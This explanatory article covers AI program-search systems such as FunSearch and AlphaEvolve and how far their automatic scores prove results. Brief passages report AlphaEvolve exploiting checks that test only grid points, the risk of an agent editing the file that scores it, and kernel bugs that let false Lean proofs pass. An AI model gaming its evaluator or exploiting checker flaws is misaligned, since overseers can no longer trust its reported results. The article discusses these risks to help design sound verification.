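# Automatic evaluators as a weaker form of verification in AI discovery systems

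## How evaluator-driven search works

Evaluator-driven search uses a large language model to find new algorithms and mathematical objects. The model writes thousands of candidate programs, and a separate, conventional program called the evaluator runs and scores each one. The highest-scoring candidates go back to the model to build on, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. Google DeepMind popularized the method with FunSearch, published in December 2023, and AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025.

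Evaluator-driven search suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the largest group of party guests who have never met one another can be infeasible for a computer if the party is big enough, but checking that no two members of a given group have met only requires going through each pair once.

People who rely on an AI system may be able to check the output of a program they could not have written and do not understand. If the check is good, the language model does not have to be reliable. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a methodological paper on which evidence supports which claims, summarizes this view as the idea that knowing something is roughly constructing an object that a verifier accepts. The view depends on the field having an evaluator and on that evaluator being reliable. Reliability is harder for an outsider to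 judge. An evaluator may test only some of the cases, or measure a stand-in for what its author cares about, and a search that tries thousands of programs will sometimes find one that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator.

### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem. The problem uses lists of *n* numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. These lists are called vectors, and *n* is the dimension. Vectors are added position by position, starting again from 0 after 2, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three different members add up to all zeros. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each *n*.

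Three entries add to zero in this arithmetic exactly when they are all the same or all different. The card game Set uses the same rule. Each card is a vector with four entries, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid "set". Geometrically, three vectors that add to zero lie on a line, where lines may run off one edge of the grid and come back on the opposite side.

In two dimensions there are nine vectors, which form a three-by-three grid. The four vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 are a cap set of size 4 because no three of them form a line. Each of the six pairs has exactly one third vector that would complete a line. These third vectors are 02, 20, 22, 22, 21 and 12, and none of them is in the set.

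No cap set of size 5 exists. Suppose there were one. Each row of the grid is a line and can hold at most two of the five points, so the three rows hold two, two and one. Call the point that is alone in its row P. Four lines run through P, and every other point of the grid lies on exactly one of them. P's own row contains none of the other four points in the set, so those four must lie on the remaining three lines. At least two of them are therefore on the same line through P, which puts three points of the set on one line, a contradiction.

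Neat arguments like this soon stop working as the number of dimensions grows. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, and in eight there are around 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities, far too many to try them all.

### One cycle, step by step

FunSearch has the language model write a small program that helps build a list of vectors, rather than the list itself. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues wrote a fixed skeleton that goes through all the vectors in order of priority and adds each one to the collection unless it would complete a line. Only the function `priority`, which takes a vector and returns a number, can change. Their starting version returns 0 for every vector.

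Even that version gives something. If the skeleton takes tied vectors in counting order, it keeps exactly those that contain no 2, which makes 4 vectors in two dimensions, the best possible. In eight dimensions the same rule gives 256, half the size of the record cap set that the search eventually found. Improving on the starting version then goes in a cycle:

1. The system keeps its programs in several separate populations, which it calls islands. It picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
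2. It pastes the two into a prompt, the weaker one first, under the names `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the bare header of a function called `priority_v2`. The language model writes the missing body.
3. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function in the dimensions that the user has chosen. It checks that the resulting collection really is a cap set and returns its size. If the collection contains a line, it returns nothing. Where there are several dimensions, it combines the sizes into one score, for instance by taking the mean.
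4. The system throws away programs that overran their time or memory or gave invalid output, and stores the rest on the island their parents came from. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them from a top program on one of the others.

The `priority` function outputs only preferences, so a bad one does no harm beyond producing a small cap set and a low score. Nothing the model writes enters the database just because it looks plausible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not train the model on the problem, and they think it uses little context about it. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. The results took on the order of a million samples, typically from 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators running on ordinary processors. Chance also plays a large part, as only 4 of 140 separate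 runs in eight dimensions reached the record.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues name three things that FunSearch needs: an evaluator that runs efficiently, a score that registers small improvements, and a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. The second requirement rules out many problems. Selection can favor a program that builds a cap set of 300 vectors over one that builds 256, but it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof, so they put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope.

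### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps the same cycle but loosens almost every limit on it. The table below is based on one in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025), which tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. That table came from the AlphaEvolve white paper, so it reflects the developers' view of typical behaviour, not a controlled comparison.

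| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, 10 to 20 lines at most | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time for one evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised AI chips |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Choice of model | small; larger ones did not help | the strongest models help |
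| Content of the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions plus extensive context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The row on evaluation time matters most for whether a score can be trusted. A cap set check is a few lines of code that anyone can read. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that evaluators for mathematical problems are usually still that simple. For example, an evaluator might run the evolved code to get a graph, confirm that the graph has the required property, and return its size. But the system can also use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. In that time, an evaluator may train a neural network from scratch and report how well it did, a score that depends on far more than the candidate program.

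Novikov and colleagues also let users have a separate language model call grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. These grades join the other scores that steer the search, so the evaluator, which is supposed to guard against the model's mistakes, relies partly on a model's judgment. The feature is optional, and it doesn't affect whether a final result like a cap set is valid, because code can check a cap set's defining property.

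A person defines success and supplies the evaluator, any useful background and an initial program, which can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The system then searches for better programs, usually by having the model propose search-and-replace edits to existing code. It can't handle tasks that need someone to carry out an experiment by hand.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

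In FunSearch, the evolved program builds the object directly. Georgiev and colleagues found that this wastes computing power when the score is quick to compute. A conventional search on graphs, for example, could add an edge and count again a great many times during one call to a language model.

They address this with what they call search mode, which evolves programs that search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to the model thus starts a fast search through perhaps millions of candidates. Each new program starts from the best object found so far and has to improve on it. This rewards programs that explore widely early in a run and make fine, problem-specific adjustments later. On one test problem, an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the cheapest approach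 beat the best published bound with a few dollars' worth of model calls.

Search mode often produces programs that are hard to interpret, and the last one may be useful only for refining one particular object. This hardly matters for verification, because whoever checks the object can inspect it directly and ignore the program that found it.

In generalizer mode, the user wants one program that produces a good construction for every size *n*, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. Ideally, the model spots a pattern in its own solutions for small *n* and writes it down as a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues found this mode harder, but it produced some of the results that excited them most, and one of its constructions prompted Tao to write a separate paper. Unlike in search mode, the program itself matters, because the claim covers all sizes and the evaluator has tested only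 some of them. A perfect score on every size from 1 to 50 does not show that the program works for size 51. For one construction, the team used other AI tools to write a proof covering all sizes and then check it by machine.

### Proof assistants, the stronger standard

That last kind of check uses a proof assistant, software that accepts a theorem only if a small program has verified every step of its proof. Georgiev and colleagues used Lean. A user or an AI system writes the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language with the help of a large set of convenient tools. Lean then translates the result into a bare core language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation. According to *What is the kernel?*, a documentation page on Lean's design, the two steps are separate so that nobody has to trust the tools, since an error in them could at worst produce a proof that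 the kernel rejects.

The kernel still has to be correct, and the formal statement has to express what was intended. The Lean reference manual covers proofs from possibly malicious sources, such as prize competition entrants or unaligned AI. In this case, a person writes the statement in a trusted environment, and a tool called comparator checks the submitted proof against it using the kernel, an independent checker, or both.

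The two-dimensional cap set shows what a proof assistant adds. The evaluator can confirm that 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, which proves that one of size 4 exists. But an evaluator that scores one candidate at a time can't establish that none of size 5 exists, however long the search runs without finding one, because that is a claim about every possible collection. The argument about rows and lines does prove it, and a proof assistant could check that argument step by step. However, the proof assistant's kernel returns only yes or no, which gives an evolutionary search very little guidance. Theorem proving was outside FunSearch's range for the same reason.

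### The field in late 2026

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and other groups soon wrote their own versions. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of the same approach. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), also open source, aims to use fewer samples, partly by rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones before evaluating them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, though outsiders could not run AlphaEvolve under the same conditions for a direct comparison.

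The larger change since then is in how programs are proposed. In the early systems, a model answered one request with one piece of code and could not run anything. Newer designs give a scorer to general-purpose coding agents, which are language models with tools to edit files and execute programs. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the tools help. Their agents could write and run their own experiments between submissions, but had no access to the evaluator's test cases. On two tasks, packing items into bins as they arrive and scheduling jobs in a workshop, the agents produced better programs than both OpenEvolve and the same agents without experiments. This held with each of three inexpensive models, and the agents needed far fewer calls to the evaluator to reach the others' final quality.

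An agent that can edit files might also edit the file that scores it, so designers have to decide where to put the evaluator. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which searches for faster ways to compute quantities in particle physics, keeps the evaluator outside the area the agent can write to. *RadonBench* (2026), which applies OpenEvolve to problems in combinatorial geometry, lets only four functions change and recomputes the properties of every returned candidate after the run ends. *EPOCH* (2026) adds rules about what support a candidate needs before the system may keep it as a discovery.

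The method has become a commercial product. Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers from December 2025 and to all of them on 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that customers must supply a seed program and an evaluator, and that the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines. The testimonials they include are advertising but give an idea of the scale. The payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports that its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. With thousands of candidates in a run, though, the benchmark largely determines which programs the engineers review.

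## What a score can and cannot prove

An evaluator's verdict can be as strong as a mathematical proof when four conditions hold:

1. The claim says that an object with some property exists, or it follows from the existence of such an object.
2. The evaluator decides that property exactly, without rounding or sampling.
3. The property in the code is the property in the claim.
4. The trusted code, meaning all the software that must be correct for the verdict to be correct, ran correctly.

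The two-dimensional cap set 00, 01, 10 and 11 meets all four conditions. The claim is that a cap set of size 4 exists, the check takes a few additions of whole numbers, the code tests the definition itself, and anyone can redo the check by hand. If a condition fails, a passing score supports a weaker claim than it seems to, and the claim it seems to support may be false.

### Existence and optimality

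A valid construction proves that something this good exists, but leaves open whether anything better does. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, involves both questions. It asks how few non-overlapping rectangular tiles can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares if every row and every column must keep exactly one uncovered square. A four-by-four version is small enough to draw, with letters for tiles and dots for uncovered squares:

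```
A . B B
A E E .
. E E C
D D . C
```

A short program can confirm that the five tiles don't overlap and that each row and column has one dot, which proves that five tiles are enough. Showing that four are too few takes either an argument or a check of every possible layout. Checking every layout is feasible for this grid but not for the full one.

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve only to search for a construction. The evolved function took a size *n* and returned a tiling of the *n* by *n* grid. Its score was the number of tiles plus a penalty for invalid layouts, so lower was better. The penalty was infinite if two tiles overlapped. Otherwise it was the sum, over all rows and columns, of how far the number of uncovered squares was from one. An easy construction uses 2*n* − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for the contest's 2025 by 2025 grid. The minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, rounded up, which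 gives 2,112. AlphaEvolve found tilings that reach the minimum when *n* is a perfect square, as 2025 is.

The search did not show that 2,112 was the minimum. The best score would have been the same if a tiling with 2,111 tiles existed and AlphaEvolve had missed it. The proof that no such tiling exists is separate, and Georgiev and colleagues call it the more difficult part of the problem and consider it beyond what AlphaEvolve can currently handle.

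Even a record that has stood for years may not be the maximum. Fawzi, one of FunSearch's creators, gives 496 in his lecture slides, *FunSearch* (2026), as the size of the largest known cap set in eight dimensions before the system found one of 512. For large *n*, the maximum size in *n* dimensions grows roughly like *c* to the power *n*, where *c* is unknown. The slides list a lower bound on *c* of 2.220, which comes from constructions, and a best upper bound of 2.75, which comes from a 2017 argument by Ellenberg and Gijswijt. Better constructions can raise the lower bound but can't reduce the upper one.

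Some claims about every possible case can be proved with a single object. For example, writing *x*² − 4*x* + 7 as (*x* − 2)² + 3 proves that it is never below 3, because a square is never negative. A program can check this certificate by multiplying out the bracket and comparing coefficients. Fawzi and Mostafa Taheri are using program search to find more compact certificates of this kind for polynomials in many variables.

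The step from the object to the claim needs its own proof. For the polynomial this takes one line, but in research it can be a long theorem. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) gives guidelines for AI-assisted work in information theory. Under them, a rigorous numerical certificate can't establish a theorem until someone has verified the argument connecting the two. *Machine-Guided Recurrence Boundary Theory for Nahm Sums* (2026) contains two computations that compare infinite series term by term. One stops at the 150th power and counts only as a sanity check. The other is part of the proof because it continues past a certain bound, and a theorem guarantees that if the series agree that far, they agree everywhere.

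A program can also check a formal proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), a paper on the logic of verification, explains that a checker can determine whether a given candidate is a proof, but no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that none exists, and the same is true of failing to find a larger cap set.

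### Grids, rounding and samples

Suppose the claim is that a function is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. An evaluator can't try every point, so it tries the evenly spaced points *k*/*N*, for *k* from 0 to *N*. Now take the candidate

f(*x*) = cos(2π*Nx*) − 1/2.

At every grid point the cosine has gone through a whole number of turns and equals 1, so f equals 1/2. Halfway between two grid points the cosine equals −1, so f equals −3/2. The function passes every test by a comfortable margin, yet it is negative on two-thirds of the interval. Doubling the number of grid points rules out this function, but then cos(4π*Nx*) − 1/2 passes instead.

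An ordinary function is unlikely, by accident, to be positive at every grid point but not between them. An optimizer may find such a function if it scores higher, and Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited checks that tested positivity at finitely many points instead of everywhere. With a proved limit on how fast the function can change between grid points, such a check could establish positivity everywhere.

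Rounding is a smaller version of the same problem. In Python's floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is greater than 0.3. This is harmless unless a new record beats the old one by a similarly small margin. For *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve evolved a program that computes an upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size. Because the program used floating-point numbers, the researchers didn't rely on its score as a proof. They rounded the final solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything, replacing each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction that kept the upper bound valid.

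An exact result can be weaker than the score suggested. *NeuralCert* (2026) searches for functions that give lower bounds on a mathematical constant. In its worked example, the search reported 1.9966686079, but the certified bound for the same function was about 0.025 lower, so the proof supports only the first decimal place of the reported value.

Tests on randomly sampled inputs can put a statistical upper limit on a program's failure rate. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of all inputs, it passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

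The bound covers only inputs drawn the same way as the tests. A sorting program could pass 10,000 tests on random lists and still crash on an empty list if none of the tests included one. The bound also assumes that someone chose the program before running the tests, so it doesn't hold when a search uses the tests to pick the program. A program that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has about 1 chance in 22,000 of passing 10,000 tests. If a search tried 100,000 such programs, each with different flaws, four or five would pass on average. The 3/*n* rule would put their failure rate below 3 in 10,000, but the true rate is 10 in 10,000. Testing the final program on fresh inputs avoids this error.

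If there are finitely many possible inputs, an evaluator can be exact by trying all of them instead of a sample. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below $10^{14}$* (2026) does this for a conjecture about powerful numbers, which are whole numbers divisible by the square of each of their prime factors. The conjecture is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. The computation proves it for every number below 100 trillion and leaves it open above that.

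### When the code states a different claim

In January 2026, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof quickly proved an inequality for a Lean project on the prime number theorem. The proof was valid, but the inequality was the wrong one. Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that the formal statement used whole-number division, which rounds 3/2 down to 1, so the term *n* to the power 3/2 became *n*. An AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, had written the formal statement, and Tao took the blame for not reviewing it carefully enough. He notes that the statement looked right and that Lean raised no error. A human formalizer might have noticed that the statement was suspiciously easy to prove.

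Tao considers this a minor setback, since the mistake would have come to light when someone tried to use the inequality later in the project. That safeguard works for lemmas, the intermediate results that other proofs rely on, but not for the final theorem. It may also fail for an isolated record from an evolutionary search, if no later work uses it.

The Olympiad problem had a similar mismatch. The prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every *n*, but the evaluator scored programs only on perfect squares. When Georgiev and colleagues ran one of the resulting programs on all sizes, it was optimal on perfect squares and inconsistent elsewhere, because the best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that works in general. The scores were accurate, but they supported a narrower claim than the one in the prompt.

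Using an AI system to write the formal statement doesn't remove this risk. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tested how well AI agents could translate numerical software problems into Lean. The agents were good at filling in proofs once the overall design was fixed, but when they chose the design themselves, they sometimes changed the numerical meaning of a problem, weakened the theorem or added unsound assumptions. Results improved most when experts specified in advance what the formal objects had to represent. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) proposes that journals require a named person to certify that a formal statement expresses the intended question. It describes this certification as the only step that cannot be automated. That claim may prove too strong, but the case studies suggest that the step has not been automated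 yet.

### A Python scorer and a proof kernel

To verify a cap set of 512 vectors, a Python scorer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the vector completing the line isn't in the set. The trusted code is the scorer, the Python interpreter and any libraries that the scorer calls. *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026), a result in voting theory, lists what its own check depends on, including five verification scripts, three fixed data files, and Python's arithmetic for whole numbers and fractions. The list leaves out the numerical libraries that helped to find the certificates, since an error in those could at worst produce a certificate that the scripts reject. The scripts also stop if Python is set to skip `assert` lines, because a checker made of such lines would then accept anything.

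A proof assistant checks every theorem with one small program, its kernel, and many people have reason to look for mistakes in it. A typical scorer is written for a single problem, and perhaps only its author has read it.

But kernels have bugs too. On 25 July 2026, someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. According to Openwall (2026), a computer security site, both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted the false proof. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July (Lean, 2026), the kernel mishandled certain definitions, and a malicious program could use the mistake to prove anything. Nanoda didn't share the bug but had an unrelated one, and a proof could exploit both at once. Comparator, Lean's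 tool for checking untrusted proofs, didn't prevent the attack. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that this "is going to keep happening."

These were deliberate attacks, and someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. An AI system that gets a reward whenever the checker accepts its output is closer to an attacker. AI systems can also help find the flaws. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which did not affect comparator and which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. How carefully to check a proof therefore depends on where it came from, and Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes between a proof by the user, one by someone the user trusts and one by someone trying to trick the user.

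Users can also enlarge the trusted code without noticing. Lean's `native_decide` shortcut runs compiled code and accepts its answer without having the kernel check each step, so the compiler has to be correct as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used it to obtain a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. For one unusual operation on text, the compiled code returned a whole string, although Lean's logical definition says that the result is empty. This contradiction can be used to prove anything. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed that the proof also depended on the compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that anyone who scores AI systems on Lean proofs check that list, use patched versions and apply the strictest verification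 when a proof earns a reward in training.

Similar errors affect other verification software. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects, which can let a false claim through, in three proof checkers and five solvers (programs that search for a solution or report that none exists). Some of the solvers wrongly reported that a problem had no solution. One defense is to write the check twice. The computation on powerful numbers splits its range into 3,524 pieces, and the certificate for each piece passes only if Lean's enumeration matches that of a separate Python program. The Collatz episode shows that this defense can fail, since two checkers with different bugs can both accept a false proof designed to fool them both.

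For a simple finite object, a 20-line scorer may be easier to trust than a proof assistant, because a person can read all of it. The proof assistant's advantage grows when the claim covers infinitely many cases or the argument is too long to read. Either way, a person has to state the right claim. Lean's guidance on comparator says that its verdict is meaningful only if the theorem statement in the trusted file is correct. Likewise, a scorer's result is meaningful only if the scorer tests the right property.

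### Five kinds of check, ranked

The table orders checks from weakest to strongest by the claim that a pass supports.

| Check | Claim that a pass supports | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified text | The model proposed this answer | The model |
| Sampled test | The program works on the tested inputs and, if the tests were random and fresh, fails on less than about 3/*n* of similar ones | The test code, the expected answers and the way of drawing inputs |
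| Numerical evaluator | The property holds at the checked points, up to a tolerance | The scorer, the floating-point arithmetic and the assumption that nothing goes wrong between the points |
| Exact evaluator | An object with the coded property exists, along with anything that provably follows | The scorer, the exact arithmetic and any theorem that links the object to the claim |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement is true, even if it covers infinitely many cases | The kernel, the permitted axioms and the definitions in the statement |

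The ranking of the two middle checks, sampled and numerical, is loose. Ten random points would catch the cosine function in all but 1 of 59,049 attempts, while a grid of a million points can miss it. An exact evaluator and a proof assistant can also be equally conclusive about a claim that both can express, such as the existence of a particular cap set.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, uses similar categories for mathematics. It runs each claim through two mathematical software packages and Lean, then reports the strongest evidence that any of them found. A claim counts as refuted only if there is a counterexample or a proof of the opposite, and a failed attempt to confirm it is inconclusive. Lean can accept an incomplete proof if the user marks the gap with the word `sorry`, so the framework rejects proofs with such gaps. *Ramanujan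 Challenge Results* (2026) reports that the organizers of a mathematical challenge gave only partial credit to Lean code that assumed known theorems without formal proof.

A search can combine several kinds of check, using fast ones to reject the many bad candidates and slower ones for the few good ones. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) evolves controllers, programs that steer a physical system, and looks for mathematical certificates that they behave properly. On its simpler problems, a quick numerical test discards clearly bad candidates. An exact check with fractions then takes milliseconds, fast enough to run inside the search. A candidate that passes already contains the data for a Lean proof, so Lean doesn't have to search for one.

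Proxy evaluators score a stand-in for the performance that the user wants. How well the stand-in predicts that performance is a separate question from how rigorously the score is verified. A formula that counts arithmetic operations exactly can still favor the slower of two programs, because running time also depends on how a program moves data through memory. A machine-checked proof of the count wouldn't make it a better predictor of speed. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* makes the general point that no verifier can settle an empirical claim from axioms and definitions alone, since the answer depends on the world. Only measurement can show how closely a simulator or formula matches real performance.

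### Where trusted evaluators exist

Fawzi's slides present the evaluator as a way to handle an unreliable language model. He writes that asking the model directly for a large cap set does not work because the researchers don't trust the model. FunSearch instead combines the model's proposals with fast, trusted verification. He relates this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The fixed skeleton is a further safeguard because it outputs a cap set whatever priorities the model proposes.

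This argument is convincing for cap sets, where all four conditions hold. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* limits the argument to fields with a reliable evaluator. It lists algorithms, proofs, code and compiler optimization as suitable, while complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators. According to the paper, a pass in a suitable field shows that the candidate satisfies the stated constraints, but doesn't by itself explain why it works or establish anything about the world outside the formal problem.

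The two positions are compatible, and the practical disagreement is over how far people can extend the method by writing more evaluators. People can write a scoring function for almost anything, including a school timetable or a drug candidate. For the timetable, code can check exactly that no teacher has two classes at once, but not whether the pupils will learn more. For the drug, a program can score a predicted effect on a disease, but it still takes a clinical trial to find out whether patients recover.

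## Results whose check is already a proof

Many of the best-known results from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are constructions that meet all four conditions for a conclusive check, so anyone who runs a correct checker on them has proved the claim. The computation required varies widely, from about a million steps on tiny numbers for a record cap set to going through 275 billion colorings for one small graph from complexity theory. As the computation grows, people write cleverer checkers, which leaves more code to trust.

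### Cap sets and rulers

To check FunSearch's 512-vector cap set, a program goes through pairs of vectors and looks for the third vector that would complete a line. Where the two entries agree, the third vector repeats the entry, and where they differ, it takes the remaining value. Going through pairs instead of all 22 million possible triples keeps the running time to about a second, and the arithmetic involves no rounding. A skeptic has to trust only a short loop, and can rewrite it in another programming language in a few minutes.

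Finite cap sets also give bounds for arbitrarily large dimensions. If A is a cap set in *m* dimensions and B is a cap set in *n* dimensions, then the vectors that consist of a member of A followed by a member of B form a cap set in *m* + *n* dimensions. If three different members of this set formed a line, their first parts would add up to zero. Three vectors that add up to zero are either all different or all the same. The first parts can't be all different, because A contains no line, so they are all the same. The second parts are all the same for the same reason, which contradicts the assumption that the three members are different.

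Four vectors in two dimensions thus give 16 in four dimensions and 256 in eight, so the size doubles with each added dimension on average. In general, a cap set of size *N* in *n* dimensions proves that the growth rate *c* is at least the *n*th root of *N*. In eight dimensions, the old record of 496 gives a bound of 2.172, and 512 gives 2.181.

Neither number is the best available. The largest cap set in six dimensions has 112 vectors and already gives 2.196, so FunSearch's most famous record did not improve the asymptotic bound. The lower bound of 2.220 came from a more elaborate product, which combines several six-dimensional cap sets according to a finite pattern, and FunSearch found a better pattern. Code can check the pattern exactly. The theorem that such a pattern yields a cap set is older than FunSearch and has an ordinary written proof.

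A problem about rulers works the same way. A ruler with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 can measure every whole length from 1 to 6, because each is the difference between two marks. Mathematicians call such a set of marks a difference basis and want to know how small the ratio of the squared number of marks to the length can be. For this ruler, the ratio is 16/6, or about 2.667. An older theorem shows that the best ratio for length *n* approaches its smallest possible value as *n* grows, so the ratio for any single ruler is an upper bound on the limit.

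The best ruler before AlphaEvolve had 128 marks, covered every length up to 6,166 and gave a bound of 2.6571. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve could not beat this unaided, but reached 2.6390 after they showed it code for a classical family of examples. This help does not affect whether the bound is valid, because a checker only lists the differences between marks, 8,128 of them for the old record, and looks for missing lengths.

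### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues called it the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years.

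Algorithms of this type compute a set of products, each a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. The list of all the weights is a rank decomposition, and its rank is the number of multiplications.

A smaller case shows how to check one. The product of the complex numbers *a* + *bi* and *c* + *di* has real part *ac* − *bd* and imaginary part *ad* + *bc*. This seems to need four multiplications, but three are enough:

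- *p* = *ac*
- *q* = *bd*
- *r* = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)

The real part is *p* − *q* and the imaginary part is *r* − *p* − *q*. The second formula expands to *ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd* − *ac* − *bd*, so the coefficients of *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd* are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as they should be. The two outputs have eight such coefficients in total. If all eight are right, the method works for every *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which testing a few sample numbers would not show.

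Two 4-by-4 matrices and their product have 16 entries each, which makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. Of these, 64 must equal 1 and the rest 0. Each coefficient is a sum of 48 terms, so the whole check has fewer than 200,000 terms. The checker also has to list the 4,096 target values correctly, but the definition of matrix multiplication is short enough that a mistake in the list would be easy to spot.

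The weights have to be exact. A numerical search produces decimals such as 0.50003, and the evaluator rounds each weight to the nearest whole or half number before it compares coefficients. Without this step, a tolerance for small errors could let through an algorithm that is too good to be true. Suppose that the wanted outputs are *ac* and *ad* + *bc*, which no exact method of this format can compute with fewer than three multiplications. Let ε be a very small number and compute just two products, *p* = *ac* and *q* = (*a* + ε*b*)(*c* + ε*d*). Then

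(*q* − *p*)/ε = *ad* + *bc* + ε*bd*.

If ε is one millionth, seven of the eight coefficients are right and the last is one millionth instead of zero. A checker that ignored errors of that size would certify a method with two multiplications, although no exact one exists.

The exact check settles that the 48-multiplication algorithm works. Whether it was the first with so few multiplications is a question about the literature, and the answer depends on what counts as an algorithm. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published an identity for multiplying a row by a column:

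*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + *x*₃*y*₃ + *x*₄*y*₄ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) + (*x*₃ + *y*₄)(*x*₄ + *y*₃) − (*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄) − (*y*₁*y*₂ + *y*₃*y*₄)

The product of two 4-by-4 matrices combines 4 rows with 4 columns in 16 ways. Each combination needs the first two products on the right, which makes 32 multiplications. The last two brackets depend only on the row or only on the column, so computing them once for each of the 4 rows and 4 columns adds 16. The total is 48, and the method works for complex numbers. Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 in 1970. Anyone who reads AlphaEvolve's result simply as "two complex 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications" can therefore object that this had already been achieved 57 years earlier.

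The objection fails because the algorithm is meant to be used repeatedly on ever larger matrices, and Winograd's identity can't be used that way. The identity requires *x*₂*y*₂ to equal *y*₂*x*₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Strassen's method never changes the order of the factors, so the entries can themselves be matrices. The 4,096-coefficient check guarantees that AlphaEvolve's algorithm has the same property, because a product such as (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁), which mixes entries of the two matrices, does not fit the format. The evaluator therefore tested the stronger claim, that the algorithm works even when the order of multiplication matters, and the confusion arises when a summary leaves out that condition.

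Dumas and Pernet (2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a symmetry of the problem that turns the complex weights into ordinary fractions. Their version works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0, and for those a method with 47 multiplications already existed. They used the same technique to rewrite another AlphaEvolve result with fractions, a method that multiplies a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 matrix with 63 multiplications instead of 66.

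The count was still 48 multiplications in March 2026, when *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) appeared. Accuracy is separate from correctness, since two algorithms can both pass the exact check and still accumulate different amounts of rounding error when a computer runs them on decimals.

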